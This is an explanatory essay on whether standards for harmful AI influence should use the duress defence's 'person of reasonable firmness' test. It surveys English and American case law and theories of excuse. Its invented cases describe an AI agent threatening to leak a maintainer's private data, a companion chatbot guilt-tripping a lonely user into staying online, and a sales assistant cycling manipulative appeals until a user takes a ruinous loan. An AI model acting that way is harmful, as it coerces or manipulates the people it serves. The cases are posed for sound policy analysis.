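# Should AI harm standards depend on whether a reasonable person could resist?

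## The question and the terms it needs

A person who commits a crime because someone threatened to kill them can sometimes avoid conviction. English and American courts decide such cases partly by asking whether a "person of reasonable firmness" in the same position would have resisted. If that person would also have given in, the court may excuse the defendant.

Artificial intelligence raises a related problem, because chatbots, shopping assistants and software agents can argue with people, flatter them, plead with them and threaten them. Anyone who wants to forbid harmful influence needs a way to identify it. One option, modelled on the firmness test, is a resistibility standard, under which an influence is wrongful or harmful only if a specified person could not reasonably be expected to resist it. The question is whether rules about AI pressure, manipulation and coercion should include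 such a standard.

The answer matters because a message that leaves most users unmoved may seriously harm a few. Suppose a companion app with ten million users sends every one of them a plea not to log off, and one user in ten thousand cannot refuse it. Under a standard based on what an ordinary person could resist, the company has done nothing wrong, even though a thousand people are harmed. The opposite rule, which counts any message that hurts anyone as a harm, also has a drawback, because it would cover frank medical answers and charity appeals, which will hurt some people badly too.

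### Four kinds of influence

Philosophers usually sort the ways of changing someone's mind or behaviour into a few categories. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving a person reasons they can assess. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that gets a user to exercise by explaining what exercise does for the heart. They consider this generally unproblematic because it respects the user's autonomy, roughly the capacity to decide for oneself. But they allow exceptions, since good reasons can still lead someone into harm. Some choices, such as whether to become a parent, also change a person's values, so even sound advice may intrude on their right to find out who they will become.

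*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A hotel deceives its guests if it programs a booking assistant to report one room left when forty are empty, and the guests believe it. If the guests see through the message, the hotel has only attempted to deceive them, because deception requires success. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose a man truthfully tells a distrustful acquaintance that he is going to Pinsk, expecting the acquaintance to conclude that he is going to Minsk. If the acquaintance does, the man has deceived him. The requirement of intention is hard to apply to AI because, as Gabriel and colleagues point out, language models produce plausible falsehoods without obviously intending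 anyone to believe them.

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse, as a robber does with "your money or your life". An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they agree. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the starting point used for comparison. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a usual morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat another human being.

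Some definitions of coercion already depend on whether someone could reasonably be expected to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who reserve the word for incentives so strong that "it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person not to so act". Gabriel and colleagues write of "irresistible incentives" and concede that the phrase is vague, with clear cases at both ends of a spectrum and doubtful ones in the middle. The plainer definition of coercion, a threat to make someone worse off, includes weak threats because it doesn't depend on the threat's strength.

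Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. A workable definition is influence that works by misusing a person's emotions, biases or false beliefs, as when a fitness app keeps a user training by exploiting shame about their body. Philosophers have defined manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, but each account has trouble with some ordinary examples. Most people would call nagging manipulative, even though it is done openly and need not trick anyone. Hardly anyone would say the same of dressing up for a job interview, which sways the interviewer without offering much of a reason.

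Those who favour the pressure account place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion on a scale of how hard an influence is to resist. In one of their examples, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but it would be awkward, and the patient takes the drug.

Two further accounts disagree about whether resistance matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by any aim of showing the other person reasons. On that view, an attempt can be manipulative even if the target easily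 resists it.

The four kinds overlap, and a single message can belong to more than one of them.

### Standards, defences and excuses

A court applying an objective standard asks how a benchmark person would have responded, while one applying a subjective standard asks how the particular person was affected and what they could do. For example, whether a typical user would have closed the app is an objective question, and whether this user could close it after a bereavement and three weeks without sleep is a subjective one. A rule can combine the two. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a defendant's belief in a threat must be "objectively reasonable as well as subjectively genuine".

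Duress is a defence for someone who committed an offence because of a grave threat. Katz's encyclopedia article *Excuse* mentions a chiropractor who filed false medical claims and said a gangster would otherwise have killed him. Necessity is a defence for someone who broke the law to avoid a greater or grave danger, such as a motorist who drives recklessly to escape a landslide. When the danger comes from circumstances, English lawyers also speak of duress of circumstances, and the Crown Prosecution Service says the courts have largely blurred the distinction between this and necessity.

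American law keeps the two further apart, and Katz shows how odd the result can be. An escaping prisoner forces a driver at gunpoint down a mountain road where a drunk is lying in the way. The prisoner will shoot if the driver stops, so the driver runs the drunk over. Now suppose there is no prisoner but the brakes have failed, so the driver can avoid the drunk only by swerving into the abyss. Both drivers must kill or die, but the first might well have a defence of duress, while the second almost certainly would not, because no human being made the threat. An AI agent that issues a threat on nobody's instructions fits neither case neatly.

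Lawyers also separate justification from excuse. A justified act is permissible, while an excused act is wrong but the person who did it is not to blame. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification. The driver with a gun to his head has at most an excuse, because one life was at stake on each side and so he did not choose a lesser evil. The firmness test belongs with excuses. The Crown Prosecution Service describes the crucial question as whether the defendant can be excused because a reasonable person would have acted in the same way. Jurors who answer it have judged the person who gave in, but not yet whoever applied the pressure.

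### Four invented cases

In Case A, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, tries to get a change accepted into a piece of software. It threatens to publish the private data of the volunteer who maintains the software unless he accepts the change, and he refuses. Kiener reports that most theorists think coercion has to succeed, so for them this was only an attempt. Others treat coercion as a technique and would say that the agent used it. The volunteer's refusal does not prove that a person of reasonable firmness would have resisted.

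In Case B, a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will suffer if he logs off. Most people would log off anyway, but he stays night after night and loses his job. The chatbot has not threatened to do anything to him, so this looks more like a guilt trip than coercion. It is also deceptive if the company that designed the message believes its software cannot suffer. An objective standard built around the ordinary user could easily lead to the opposite verdict from a subjective standard.

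In Case C, a sales assistant tries one tailored appeal after another on a user until one leads her into a ruinous loan. The parts of this already exist. Klenk describes web-design tools that show visitors different versions of a page and automatically install whichever performs best, so a business can end up using a manipulative design that nobody chose for being manipulative. Each appeal may be easy to resist on its own. But if each independently had a 2 percent chance of working, at least one of fifty would succeed about 64 percent of the time.

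In Case D, an assistant gives a smoker such good reasons to quit that he cannot help being convinced. It has told him nothing false and has not played on his fears, and he has followed the argument and can find no flaw in it. The influence was in one sense irresistible, but few people would say that the assistant wronged him. A resistibility standard need not condemn the assistant, because the words "only if" in its definition make irresistibility necessary for a wrong but not sufficient. A cruder rule that treated every irresistible influence as wrongful would condemn it.

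### The choices inside a resistibility standard

"Could a reasonable person have resisted?" sounds like one question. Anyone drafting a rule around it has at least five things to settle.

1. Whose conduct does the rule judge? It might be the person who gave in or the one who applied the pressure, and the answers can come apart. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a third person. The threat may well be a wrongful interference with you, but it would not excuse the killing. With AI there is a further choice between the developer, the business that deployed the system and whoever gave it instructions, and in case C a choice between judging each appeal and judging the whole search.

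2. Who is the benchmark person? Candidates include an ordinary member of the public and a typical member of the group the message reaches. The second is the average-person test familiar from consumer law. A drafter could also depart from the benchmark when the influencer knows of the actual target's weakness, and hold the influencer to that weakness; this is a known-vulnerability rule. In case B it would matter whether the company knew that the user was lonely.

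3. Which traits does the benchmark person have? Give the imagined user in case B an ordinary social life and he logs off. Give him the real user's isolation and he may not. If the drafter adds every trait of the real user, including his difficulty in leaving, the objective standard has turned into a subjective one.

4. How hard must resistance be? "Could not resist" might mean that refusal was impossible, or that it was possible at a price nobody should have to pay. The maintainer in case A could refuse, and did, perhaps at the cost of seeing his home address online. Threats differ in how costly they are to resist, as Gabriel and colleagues observe, and the drafter has to say what cost is too much. Time enters as well, since a plea that is easy to ignore on Monday may not be after a hundred nights.

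5. What proves it? That someone gave in does not show that he was unable to refuse. A court could rely on jurors' sense of what people can bear, on the share of users who gave in, or on an experiment with volunteers, and these need not agree. The drafter must also decide who carries the burden of proof. In an English duress trial, once the defendant has raised enough evidence of a threat, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not acting under duress. A rule for chatbots could ask the user to show that the pressure was too much, or ask the company, which is more likely to hold the records, to show that it was not.

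## How the duress defence tests resistance to pressure

Before jurors in a duress case compare the defendant with a person of reasonable firmness, they have to decide whether someone threatened him, whether he reasonably believed the threat, and whether he broke the law because of it.

English judges take the test for duress from *Regina v Graham (Paul)*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1981. Graham had taken part in a killing and said he was afraid of a man named King. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, set out two questions for the jury. Did the defendant act, or may he have acted, because he reasonably believed King had said or done something that gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury? If so, has the prosecution made the jurors sure that "a sober person of reasonable firmness", sharing the defendant's characteristics, would not have done the same? The House of Lords,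 then the country's highest court, approved this test in *Regina v Howe* (1987).

The best-known American version is section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state legislatures. It gives a defence to someone whom another person coerced with unlawful force or the threat of it, if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". The Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted this wording, except for murder, in *State v. Toscano* (1977).

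### From the threat to the comparison

In Katz's example, William Leonardo, who staged accidents to defraud insurance companies, telephoned the chiropractor Joseph Toscano three times to demand a false medical report. Toscano put him off twice. On the third call, Leonardo reminded Toscano that he had just moved to a place with a very dark entrance, and said that Toscano and his wife would "jump at shadows" when they left it. Toscano thought about calling the police but hoped the trouble would go away. He filled in the report that weekend and received nothing for it. Soon afterwards he moved, changed his telephone number and applied for a gun permit.

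The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress because the danger was not "present, imminent and impending". The judge was following the traditional rule, under which someone threatened with later harm had to escape or go to the authorities. The jury convicted Toscano, and the judge fined him $500. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial, reasoning that the authorities cannot always stop a threatened attack. It also quoted the Code's drafters, who believed that "long and wasting pressure" could break a person down more effectively than a threat of instant destruction.

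English judges also relaxed the timing rule for a while. A consultation paper from Ireland's Law Reform Commission describes the case of two girls, aged 17 and 19, who lied in the witness box after men threatened them with violence. One of the men sat in the public gallery. The trial judge ruled out duress because nobody could have attacked the girls in a courtroom, but the Court of Appeal held that a threat can be imminent without being immediate. In the House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), Lord Bingham criticised that decision for weakening the rule and restored the requirement that the defendant reasonably believe the threat to be both imminent and immediate.

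Courts have generally been unwilling to accept milder threats. English law still requires a threat of death or serious injury. American judges have rejected the defence where the threat was to take away someone's job or food rations, assuming that a person of ordinary courage could withstand it. Most of the pressure an AI system can apply would therefore fail at this first step. If the software maintainer in case A had broken the law to keep his private data off the internet, he could not have pleaded duress in England, however frightened he was. The lonely user in case B could not have pleaded it either, because his chatbot made no threat.

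The Law Reform Commission reports an argument that jurors hardly need to compare the defendant with a firm person once they have found a reasonable fear of death or serious harm. It also considers the opposite argument, that courts could drop the minimum threat because the firmness test would screen out trivial threats. A rule against AI pressure that borrowed only the firmness test would have no minimum threat, so it would rely entirely on the second argument.

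The next step is to consider what the defendant believed. The threat need not be real, as in the Court of Appeal case *R v Conway* (1988). Francis Conway was in his car with a passenger named Tonna, who had narrowly escaped a shotgun attack a few weeks earlier. Two young men in ordinary clothes ran towards them, Tonna screamed at him to drive, and Conway sped off through narrow streets and past a no-entry sign. He said he had taken the men for assassins. They were police officers, who gave a very different account. The judges thought a jury would probably have convicted him anyway, but they quashed the conviction because the jury had never considered whether he drove out of fear for Tonna's life.

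The belief must still be reasonable, and the House of Lords refused to relax this requirement in *Hasan*. New Zealand courts, however, accept any genuine belief.

The threat must also have caused the offence. Toscano's prosecutors suggested that he had signed the form because he owed Leonardo's brother gambling debts. If jurors accepted this, the defence would fail even if Leonardo's threat would have terrified anyone.

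Hasan's trial shows how a judge explains the defence to a jury. Hasan had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He admitted breaking into a house with a knife to steal from a safe, but said that the woman's boyfriend, a drug dealer who boasted of three murders, had threatened his family and sent an armed man along with him. The judge asked the jury to decide whether threats had forced Hasan to act, and whether the same threats would have forced a reasonable person of his age and background to do the same. Even if the answer to both questions was yes, the defence would fail if he could have avoided the crime without harm to his family, or if he had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew threats were likely. The jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it.

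In explaining the reasonable person comparison, the judge told the jurors that they represented society and "set the standards of what is reasonable", and that they need not imagine a saint. American jurors get a more specific list of factors. New Jersey Courts' *Duress* (1982), a set of model instructions, tells jurors to weigh how immediate and how grave the harm was, whom it endangered, how serious the defendant's crime was, and whether he had any realistic chance of escape or official help. The seriousness of the crime matters because the same threat may excuse a false medical report but not a maiming. There is separate and considerable dispute over which of the defendant's own traits the reasonable person shares.

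Small differences in wording can also change the threshold. English jurors consider what a firm person would have done, while some Australian judges have asked what the threat might have caused a reasonable person to do. The Law Reform Commission considers the Australian wording less strict. If a firm person would give in three times out of ten, he might give in, but one could hardly say that he would. The Model Penal Code's phrase, "unable to resist", sounds stricter than either, although even a person with a gun to his head is physically able to refuse.

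### An old benchmark

The imagined person is much older than the criminal defence. Chapman (2012), in *Canadian Contractual Duress and Criminal Duress*, traces him to the Roman edict issued under the emperor Hadrian, which promised "What is done through fear I will not uphold". The fear had to be one that a "man of the most resolute character" would feel. Medieval church lawyers decided whether a forced marriage or vow was binding by asking whether the fear would have moved a "constant man".

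The standard has since become less strict. In 1823, an American court asked whether the fear was one that a man of "ordinary fortitude and courage might justly yield to". The rule's purpose has also changed, since Romans invoked it to escape bargains they had been frightened into, whereas modern defendants invoke it to escape punishment for what they did to somebody else.

### Dangers without a threatener

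The same benchmark applies in England when the danger comes from circumstances. In a 1986 case, a gang of twenty to thirty youths surrounded a driver named Willer, and one of them shouted a threat to kill him. Willer escaped by driving along the pavement at about ten miles an hour. Nobody had ordered him to drive there under threat, as in the usual kind of duress, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury should have considered the defence. Two years later, the court in Conway named this defence duress of circumstances and gave it the same limits as duress by threats.

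In *Howe*, Lord Hailsham acknowledged that duress comes from a human being's wrongful threats and necessity from other dangers, but called this "a distinction without a relevant difference". He could not see how a person of ordinary fortitude could be excused for giving way to one kind of pressure and not the other. On this reasoning, if an AI agent threatened a defendant on nobody's instructions, the defendant would face the same firmness test whether the court treated the agent as a threatener or as a dangerous circumstance.

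Unlike duress, necessity in the lesser-evil sense does not depend on whether a reasonable person could have resisted the pressure. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin because a life matters more than a door, and a braver hiker would be equally justified. The Model Penal Code covers such cases in a separate provision that does not use the "person of reasonable firmness" test.

Australia's federal Criminal Code has also dropped that person from duress. According to the Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *10.2 Duress*, the defendant must reasonably believe that someone will carry out the threat unless he commits an offence, that he has no reasonable way to make the threat ineffective, and that his conduct is a reasonable response to it. The threat doesn't have to reach a minimum severity. If someone threatens to break a driver's finger unless he parks illegally,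 a firm person might be able to endure the injury, but parking illegally is plainly the reasonable response. If the demand is to injure a stranger, refusing could well be the reasonable response, since the Department accepts that people must sometimes suffer the threatened harm.

This approach avoids guessing how much pressure an imaginary person could withstand. The Law Reform Commission worries that weighing the threat against the crime shifts attention from the person to the act, which turns an excuse into something closer to a justification. It also doubts that jurors can weigh very different harms against each other, such as a severe injury and the disclosure of information that endangers national security.

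### Reasons for an objective standard

The Model Penal Code's drafters worried that the law might ask too much of defendants. They called it "hypocritical" to condemn a person under a standard that his judges would not affirm that they "should and could" meet themselves. But they also rejected cowardice as a defence, so they set the standard at what normal members of the community can manage, even when the defendant is more timid than that.

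The charge of hypocrisy is a good argument against requiring heroism. It is a weaker argument for holding a timid person to a standard he cannot meet, even if his judges could. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed asking whether the defendant himself could reasonably be expected to resist. It argued that denying the defence to unusually weak people would be futile. The drafters' argument also depends on judges knowing what they would do under threat, and obedience experiments give some reason to doubt that people can predict this.

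Lord Lane argued on policy grounds that someone pleading duress should have to show the steadfastness of an ordinary citizen, for consistency with other defences. Provocation, then a partial defence to murder, required an ordinary citizen's self-control, and self-defence permitted only reasonable force. But the Law Commission later used consistency with self-defence to argue for a more generous rule, under which a defendant could rely on an honest but unreasonable belief in the threat. The Law Reform Commission replied that self-defence is a poor model because a person who acts under duress harms someone innocent.

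The strongest argument for the objective standard is that it protects that innocent person. The householder whom Hasan burgled had threatened nobody, and if the law excused anyone who panicked, he would have had to bear the harm caused by another man's timidity. This argument does not apply to many AI cases. The user in case B loses his own job and the borrower in case C takes on her own ruinous loan, so neither has passed the harm on to a third party who needs protection from their weakness.

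The deterrence argument is more doubtful. The Victorian judge and historian James Fitzjames Stephen argued that the law should forbid a crime most clearly when the temptation to commit it is strongest. But a nineteenth-century Alabama court observed that people who had chosen to die rather than kill had done so from "other motives than the fear of legal punishment". Someone with a gun to his head may not be thinking about prison. Stephen's argument works better for slower pressure such as Leonardo's, where the victim has several days to consider going to the police.

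### Why duress excuses anyone

Behind these arguments lies a disagreement about what the excuse is for. Finkelstein (1995), in *Duress*, divides the usual explanations into two families.

Voluntarist theories hold that fear took away the defendant's control. English judges used this idea in 1971 when they spoke of a will "overborne by threats". Finkelstein objects that a coerced person normally knows exactly what he is doing. Robbing a bank to save one's life may take careful planning, and the robber acts for a very good reason. Soldiers can train themselves to withstand torture, but nobody can train themselves to resist an epileptic seizure. These theories would also excuse too much. Few people would excuse a man for robbing a bank to keep his new sports car, even if he was overwhelmed by fear of losing it.

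Welfarist theories base the duress defence on the claim that giving in was the lesser evil. Finkelstein replies that this makes duress the same as necessity and leaves its main limits unexplained. If only the balance of harm matters, the threat of a broken finger should excuse illegal parking, and it should not matter whether the danger was imminent. The theory would even permit a person under threat to kill one person in order to save several. A rule-based version, which asks whether a general rule allowing the defence would do more good than harm, helps explain some of the limits. For instance, refusing the defence to people who join violent gangs may discourage them from joining. But this version still cannot easily explain why the defence requires a threat of death or serious injury.

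In her view, the Model Penal Code mixes two incompatible ideas. "Unable to resist" comes from voluntarist theories, while "reasonable firmness" sets a standard that frightened people have to meet. She proposes that courts excuse people whose actions come from dispositions that everyone endorses, such as loyalty to family and a normal concern for one's own survival. The act is still wrong and fully intentional, but it is understandable. She cites in support section 35 of the German Criminal Code, which excuses people who act to save themselves or someone close to them unless they could be expected to cope with the danger. More can be expected of a firefighter than of a bystander, even if both feel the same fear.

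Finkelstein's case against the Code's mixture depends on her assumption that a defence should have a single rationale. *Killing Under Duress* (1989) starts instead from the view that some coerced acts are justified, some are excused because the person was not fully responsible, and others are excused although he was. Her objection to the overborne will does not depend on which view is correct. If she is right, a rule against irresistible AI influence should not require proof that a user lost control of himself, since even the clearest cases of duress would fail that test.

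In *A Utilitarian Theory of Duress* (1999), Hill agrees that coerced acts are voluntary but finds moral accounts of the defence too vague to guide a judge. He bases the excuse on deterrence. He argues that punishment is justified by the crimes it prevents, so there is no point in punishing an act that the prospect of punishment could not have prevented. Jeremy Bentham and Thomas Hobbes reasoned similarly about people in immediate fear of death.

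Finkelstein had already raised two difficulties for this line of thought. Courts accept threats less serious than death as grounds for duress, and a legislature could always increase the penalty until it outweighed the threat. She also mentions the philosopher Anthony Kenny's point that if coerced crimes are hard to deter, that might be a reason to punish them more harshly. Still, Hill's theory has the advantage of making resistance a question of fact, namely whether people facing this threat would have refused if they had expected to go to prison for giving in.

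### What most people would do and what they ought to do

"Reasonable" can describe how people behave or how they should. On a statistical reading, a person of reasonable firmness does what most people would do under the same threat. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-231* comes close to this reading when it bases duress on the principle that the law should not condemn what "most persons would do in similar circumstances". On a normative reading, a person of reasonable firmness does what people ought to be able to do, whether or not most would. The judge in Hasan's trial leaned towards the normative reading when he told jurors to set the standard.

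The two readings usually agree, because people tend to base their expectations of others on what they see others do, but the readings differ on murder. The case note *R v Howe & Bannister* describes how Howe and Bannister took part in beating one victim under threat of similar treatment. The next night, a man named Murray ordered them to strangle a nineteen-year-old, and they obeyed. The House of Lords held that duress is never a defence to murder, so it made no difference how many people would have done the same.

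Lord Hailsham's explanation makes it hard to treat this as a separate rule that reveals nothing about the meaning of "reasonable". He said a reasonable man might reflect that an innocent life is at least as valuable as his own or that of someone he loves. This is a view about what a person should take into account, so a survey showing that nine parents in ten would kill a stranger to save their child would not refute it.

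Other legal systems have different rules. The Model Penal Code allows duress as a defence to murder, New Jersey lets it reduce murder to manslaughter, and section 35 of the German criminal code can excuse a killing. The English rule may change. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) reopened the question, and Rozenberg's *Murder, she wrote* (2026) reports that a consultation on defences should follow in summer 2027, with final recommendations in 2028.

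A rule about AI would have to choose between the readings in much less dramatic cases. Suppose a chatbot's plea keeps seven in ten users online for another ten minutes. Statistically, the ordinary user gives in, but a jury could decide that adults ought to be able to close an app. Or suppose an AI agent threatens to publish people's intimate photographs unless they pay, and two in ten do. Most people resist, but a jury could reasonably decide that nobody should have to resist such a threat.

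## Which personal traits count in judging firmness

In *Graham*, Lord Lane said the person of reasonable firmness shares the defendant's characteristics, but he did not list them. If none counted, jurors could end up comparing a frightened fourteen-year-old with a grown man, but counting them all would make the comparison meaningless.

### Forty purchases on credit

To decide which personal traits count in judging firmness, English judges rely mostly on the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Bowen* (1996). Between January 1992 and June 1994, a taxi driver named Cecil Bowen bought goods on instant credit from electrical shops about forty times. He paid a deposit each time but never finished paying. The credit came to about £20,000, and he told the police he had sold the goods to make a "quick buck".

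At his trial he gave a different account. He said that two men had accosted him in a pub and threatened to petrol-bomb him and his family unless he obtained goods for them, and that he had kept this from the police because he feared what the men would do. Two witnesses, both with convictions for dishonesty, supported him and described him as a simple man who had trouble reading and needed a lot of help with his job.

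The defence's psychologist reported that he had an IQ of 68, a reading age of six years and eight months, and abnormal suggestibility. The prosecution's psychologist thought that his IQ was higher and that he might be faking.

The judge told jurors to compare Bowen with a normal person of his age and sex who was not particularly nervous. They convicted him, and he received eighteen months in prison. His barrister appealed, arguing that the judge should have told jurors to imagine a person who shared Bowen's characteristics.

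The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal and set out principles for later cases. Jurors may not give the imagined person a defendant's timidity, pliability or susceptibility to threats if he is merely weaker than a normal person. They may make an allowance if he belongs to a category of people they think less able to resist pressure. The judges' examples were age, pregnancy, serious physical disability, recognised psychiatric conditions and "possibly sex", though they added that many women would consider themselves as brave as men. A psychiatrist may give evidence about a recognised condition if people who have it are generally more susceptible to threats, but may not tell the jury that a defendant without one is unusually timid. Weakness caused by drink, drugs or glue-sniffing never counts. The judges thought only age and sex would be relevant in most cases.

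Bowen's barrister conceded that his suggestibility was irrelevant, but argued that a man with an IQ of 68 might be less able to seek police protection. The judges replied that low intelligence, short of mental impairment, does not make people less courageous. That may be true, but her argument was about his ability to find a way out, not his courage. The judges themselves counted serious physical disability because it can hinder self-protection, and being unable to work out whom to ask for help can hinder it in a similar way.

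The ruling probably made little difference to Bowen. The trial judge had twice told jurors to acquit if they thought his story about the petrol bombs might be true, and they convicted him, so they probably did not believe it.

### "A contradiction in terms"

The judges in *Bowen* excluded timidity because of a logical argument from three earlier appeals. In *R v Horne* (1994), the defendant wanted to call psychiatric evidence that he was unusually pliable. The court held that jurors could not imagine a person of reasonable firmness who was also pliant, because that would be "a contradiction in terms". In *R v Hegarty* (1994), the judges refused to give the imagined person the defendant's "grossly elevated neurotic state". In *R v Hurst* (1995), a psychiatrist would have described how childhood sexual abuse might have affected the defendant. Lord Justice Beldam found it hard to see how a person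 of reasonable firmness could have a personality that lacked firmness, although he acknowledged that personal characteristics are difficult to separate.

It is a contradiction to call a person both firm and not firm, but the traits that *Bowen* allows also reduce firmness. Age counts because a young person may be less robust than a mature one. Learned helplessness, which the judges gave as an example of a qualifying condition, includes an inability to stand up to an abuser. If the contradiction excluded every trait that makes a person easier to frighten, it would clearly exclude learned helplessness.

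Courts can avoid this result by defining reasonable firmness as the firmness one can fairly expect from someone of a given age or with a given illness. A fourteen-year-old can then be firm without contradiction, but so can a person of low intelligence or someone whom childhood abuse has left fearful. The circularity argument proves that a court cannot allow for every weakness and still have an objective standard, but choosing which weaknesses to leave out is a moral decision that logic doesn't settle.

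### Weakness caused by the threatener

*R v Emery* (1993) concerned a woman whose eleven-month-old child had died. She said that fear of the child's father had destroyed her capacity to act independently. Doctors told the jury about post-traumatic stress disorder and learned helplessness, in which prolonged violence leaves a victim unable to resist the abuser and too dependent on him to seek help. The jury rejected her defence and convicted her of cruelty, and convicted the father of cruelty and assault. When she appealed against her four-year sentence, Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, approved the trial judge's decision to admit expert evidence on a condition that the public knew little about, but said that the doctors should not have gone on to support her credibility.

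Lord Taylor said the question for the doctors was whether a woman of reasonable firmness with Emery's characteristics, "if abused in the manner which she said", would have had her will crushed. This wording is useful because it lets jurors start with a firm woman and consider what the abuse would have done to her, whereas *Bowen* has them imagine a reasonable person who already has the psychiatric condition. She can be firm at the start and still have her will crushed, because anyone's firmness can wear out.

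This approach works best when the person making the threat caused the defendant's weakness. It is less helpful to a defendant like Hurst, whose defence relied on abuse she suffered as a child.

Learned helplessness came up again in the Court of Appeal's *R v Coats* (2013), usually cited as *R v GAC*. Goldie Coats was 23 and three months pregnant when customs officers stopped her and an eighteen-year-old companion returning from Jamaica with 1.26 kilograms of cocaine. At her trial she said she knew nothing about the drugs and nobody had threatened her. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to ten years.

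Her former partner, Chesham Walters, later went to prison for murder. A psychiatrist, Gillian Mezey, then concluded that Walters had severely and repeatedly abused Coats, that she suffered from battered woman's syndrome, and that she had no real option when he told her to import the drugs. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred the case to the Court of Appeal.

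Mezey and the prosecution's psychiatrist agreed that the syndrome was a variant of post-traumatic stress disorder and would be significant for duress if Coats had been suffering from it, but they disagreed about whether she had. Her barrister argued that learned helplessness would have prevented her from seeing any way to avoid the crime. Bowen's barrister had made a similar argument about low intelligence and the police, but in Coats's case the prosecution accepted that the condition might support the defence.

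The Court of Appeal accepted this too, provided that the syndrome was severe enough to overbear the defendant's will. The judges warned that abused people may withdraw true complaints, contradict themselves and stay loyal to their abusers. But the judges did not believe Coats. She had applied for a passport many weeks before the alleged threat, and phone footage showed her dancing and joking in Jamaica. She also had her own home and had called the police on other occasions. The passport application is strong evidence because its weight does not depend on how a frightened woman should look. The dancing is weaker evidence, since Mezey thought Coats was putting on a front.

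The judges also looked for evidence that Coats had "lost her free will". The *Graham* test does not require such a loss, and requiring it is open to Finkelstein's objection that coerced people normally know what they are doing.

### What a diagnosis adds

The distinction between a psychiatric condition, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, and a timid temperament is hard to defend on moral grounds alone, because people choose neither. One could argue that the law can fairly expect people to work on their timidity, since courage improves with practice. This argument has some force for ordinary nervousness, but much less for a man with a reading age of six who believes what he is told.

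The better argument for requiring a diagnosis is that it makes weakness easier to prove. Anyone who gives in to a threat can later claim to be someone who gives in easily, and cite the crime as evidence. A diagnosis can rest on independent evidence, such as medical records from before the crime, though it doesn't always. Mezey relied heavily on what Coats told her, and the judges criticised her for not checking it against police records and Coats's own earlier accounts.

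The connection with proof is explicit in an American case, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Richard DeMarco*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 2002. DeMarco had told police that somebody had vandalised the cars of his housemate, Frank Larwa. At the alleged vandal's trial, DeMarco testified that the story was false. He said that Larwa had shot him with a BB gun and choked him to make him tell it. DeMarco's wife later testified that Larwa had also threatened to kill DeMarco or take away his disability payments.

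Prosecutors charged DeMarco with perjury. His mother testified that a blow to the head in infancy had led to several operations and left him with a metal plate, headaches and seizures. His school had told her that his intellect would not develop beyond about the level of an eight- or nine-year-old. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, and the jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial. Pennsylvania's statute uses the Model Penal Code's wording, and the majority relied on the drafters' notes to decide which traits belong to the defendant's "situation". Jurors should consider "stark, tangible factors" such as size, strength, age and health, and may consider a mental disability that is "gross and verifiable", but they should ignore temperament, intelligence, courage and moral fortitude.

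This list is close to the one in *Bowen*, but the two cases ended differently. There was evidence that both men had very low intellectual ability. The English judges treated it as irrelevant to courage, while the Pennsylvania judges treated it as a matter of health and mental capacity that the jury should have considered. DeMarco also had a history of operations, seizures and disability payments, whereas Bowen had a disputed test score. Those facts make DeMarco's weakness easier to verify, but they do not show that he was easier to frighten than Bowen.

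In *Commonwealth v. DeMarco (Concurring Opinion)*, Justice Eakin (2002) agreed that DeMarco should have a new trial but argued that the majority had brought the defendant's own mental firmness into a test that was supposed to exclude it. He expected "experts" to offer opinions in hindsight about what a defendant could have resisted, which is the question the jury has to answer. English judges try to prevent this by limiting psychiatrists to describing the condition and its usual effects, though the doctors in *Emery* went further.

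Diagnoses also go out of date. The Law Commission now regards the idea of "battered women syndrome" as outdated because it stereotypes women as passive victims who fail to make rational choices. The Howard League (2021), a penal reform charity, similarly objects to "pathologising assumptions" about the effects of domestic abuse. This criticism is a problem for *Bowen*, which favours recognised conditions. A woman who correctly predicts that her partner will beat her need not be ill, but the rule gives her a reason to present herself as ill. Lord Taylor's wording suits her better because it lets jurors ask what the violence would have done to anyone.

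### Proposals for a more subjective test

In its 1977 report 83, the Law Commission recommended that jurors ask whether "the defendant in question" could reasonably have been expected to resist the threat. They would take account of his personal characteristics, which the Commission called a most important consideration, since the same threat may be far more compelling to a weak, immature or disabled person than to a healthy one. Lord Lane quoted this passage in *Graham* before adopting a stricter test.

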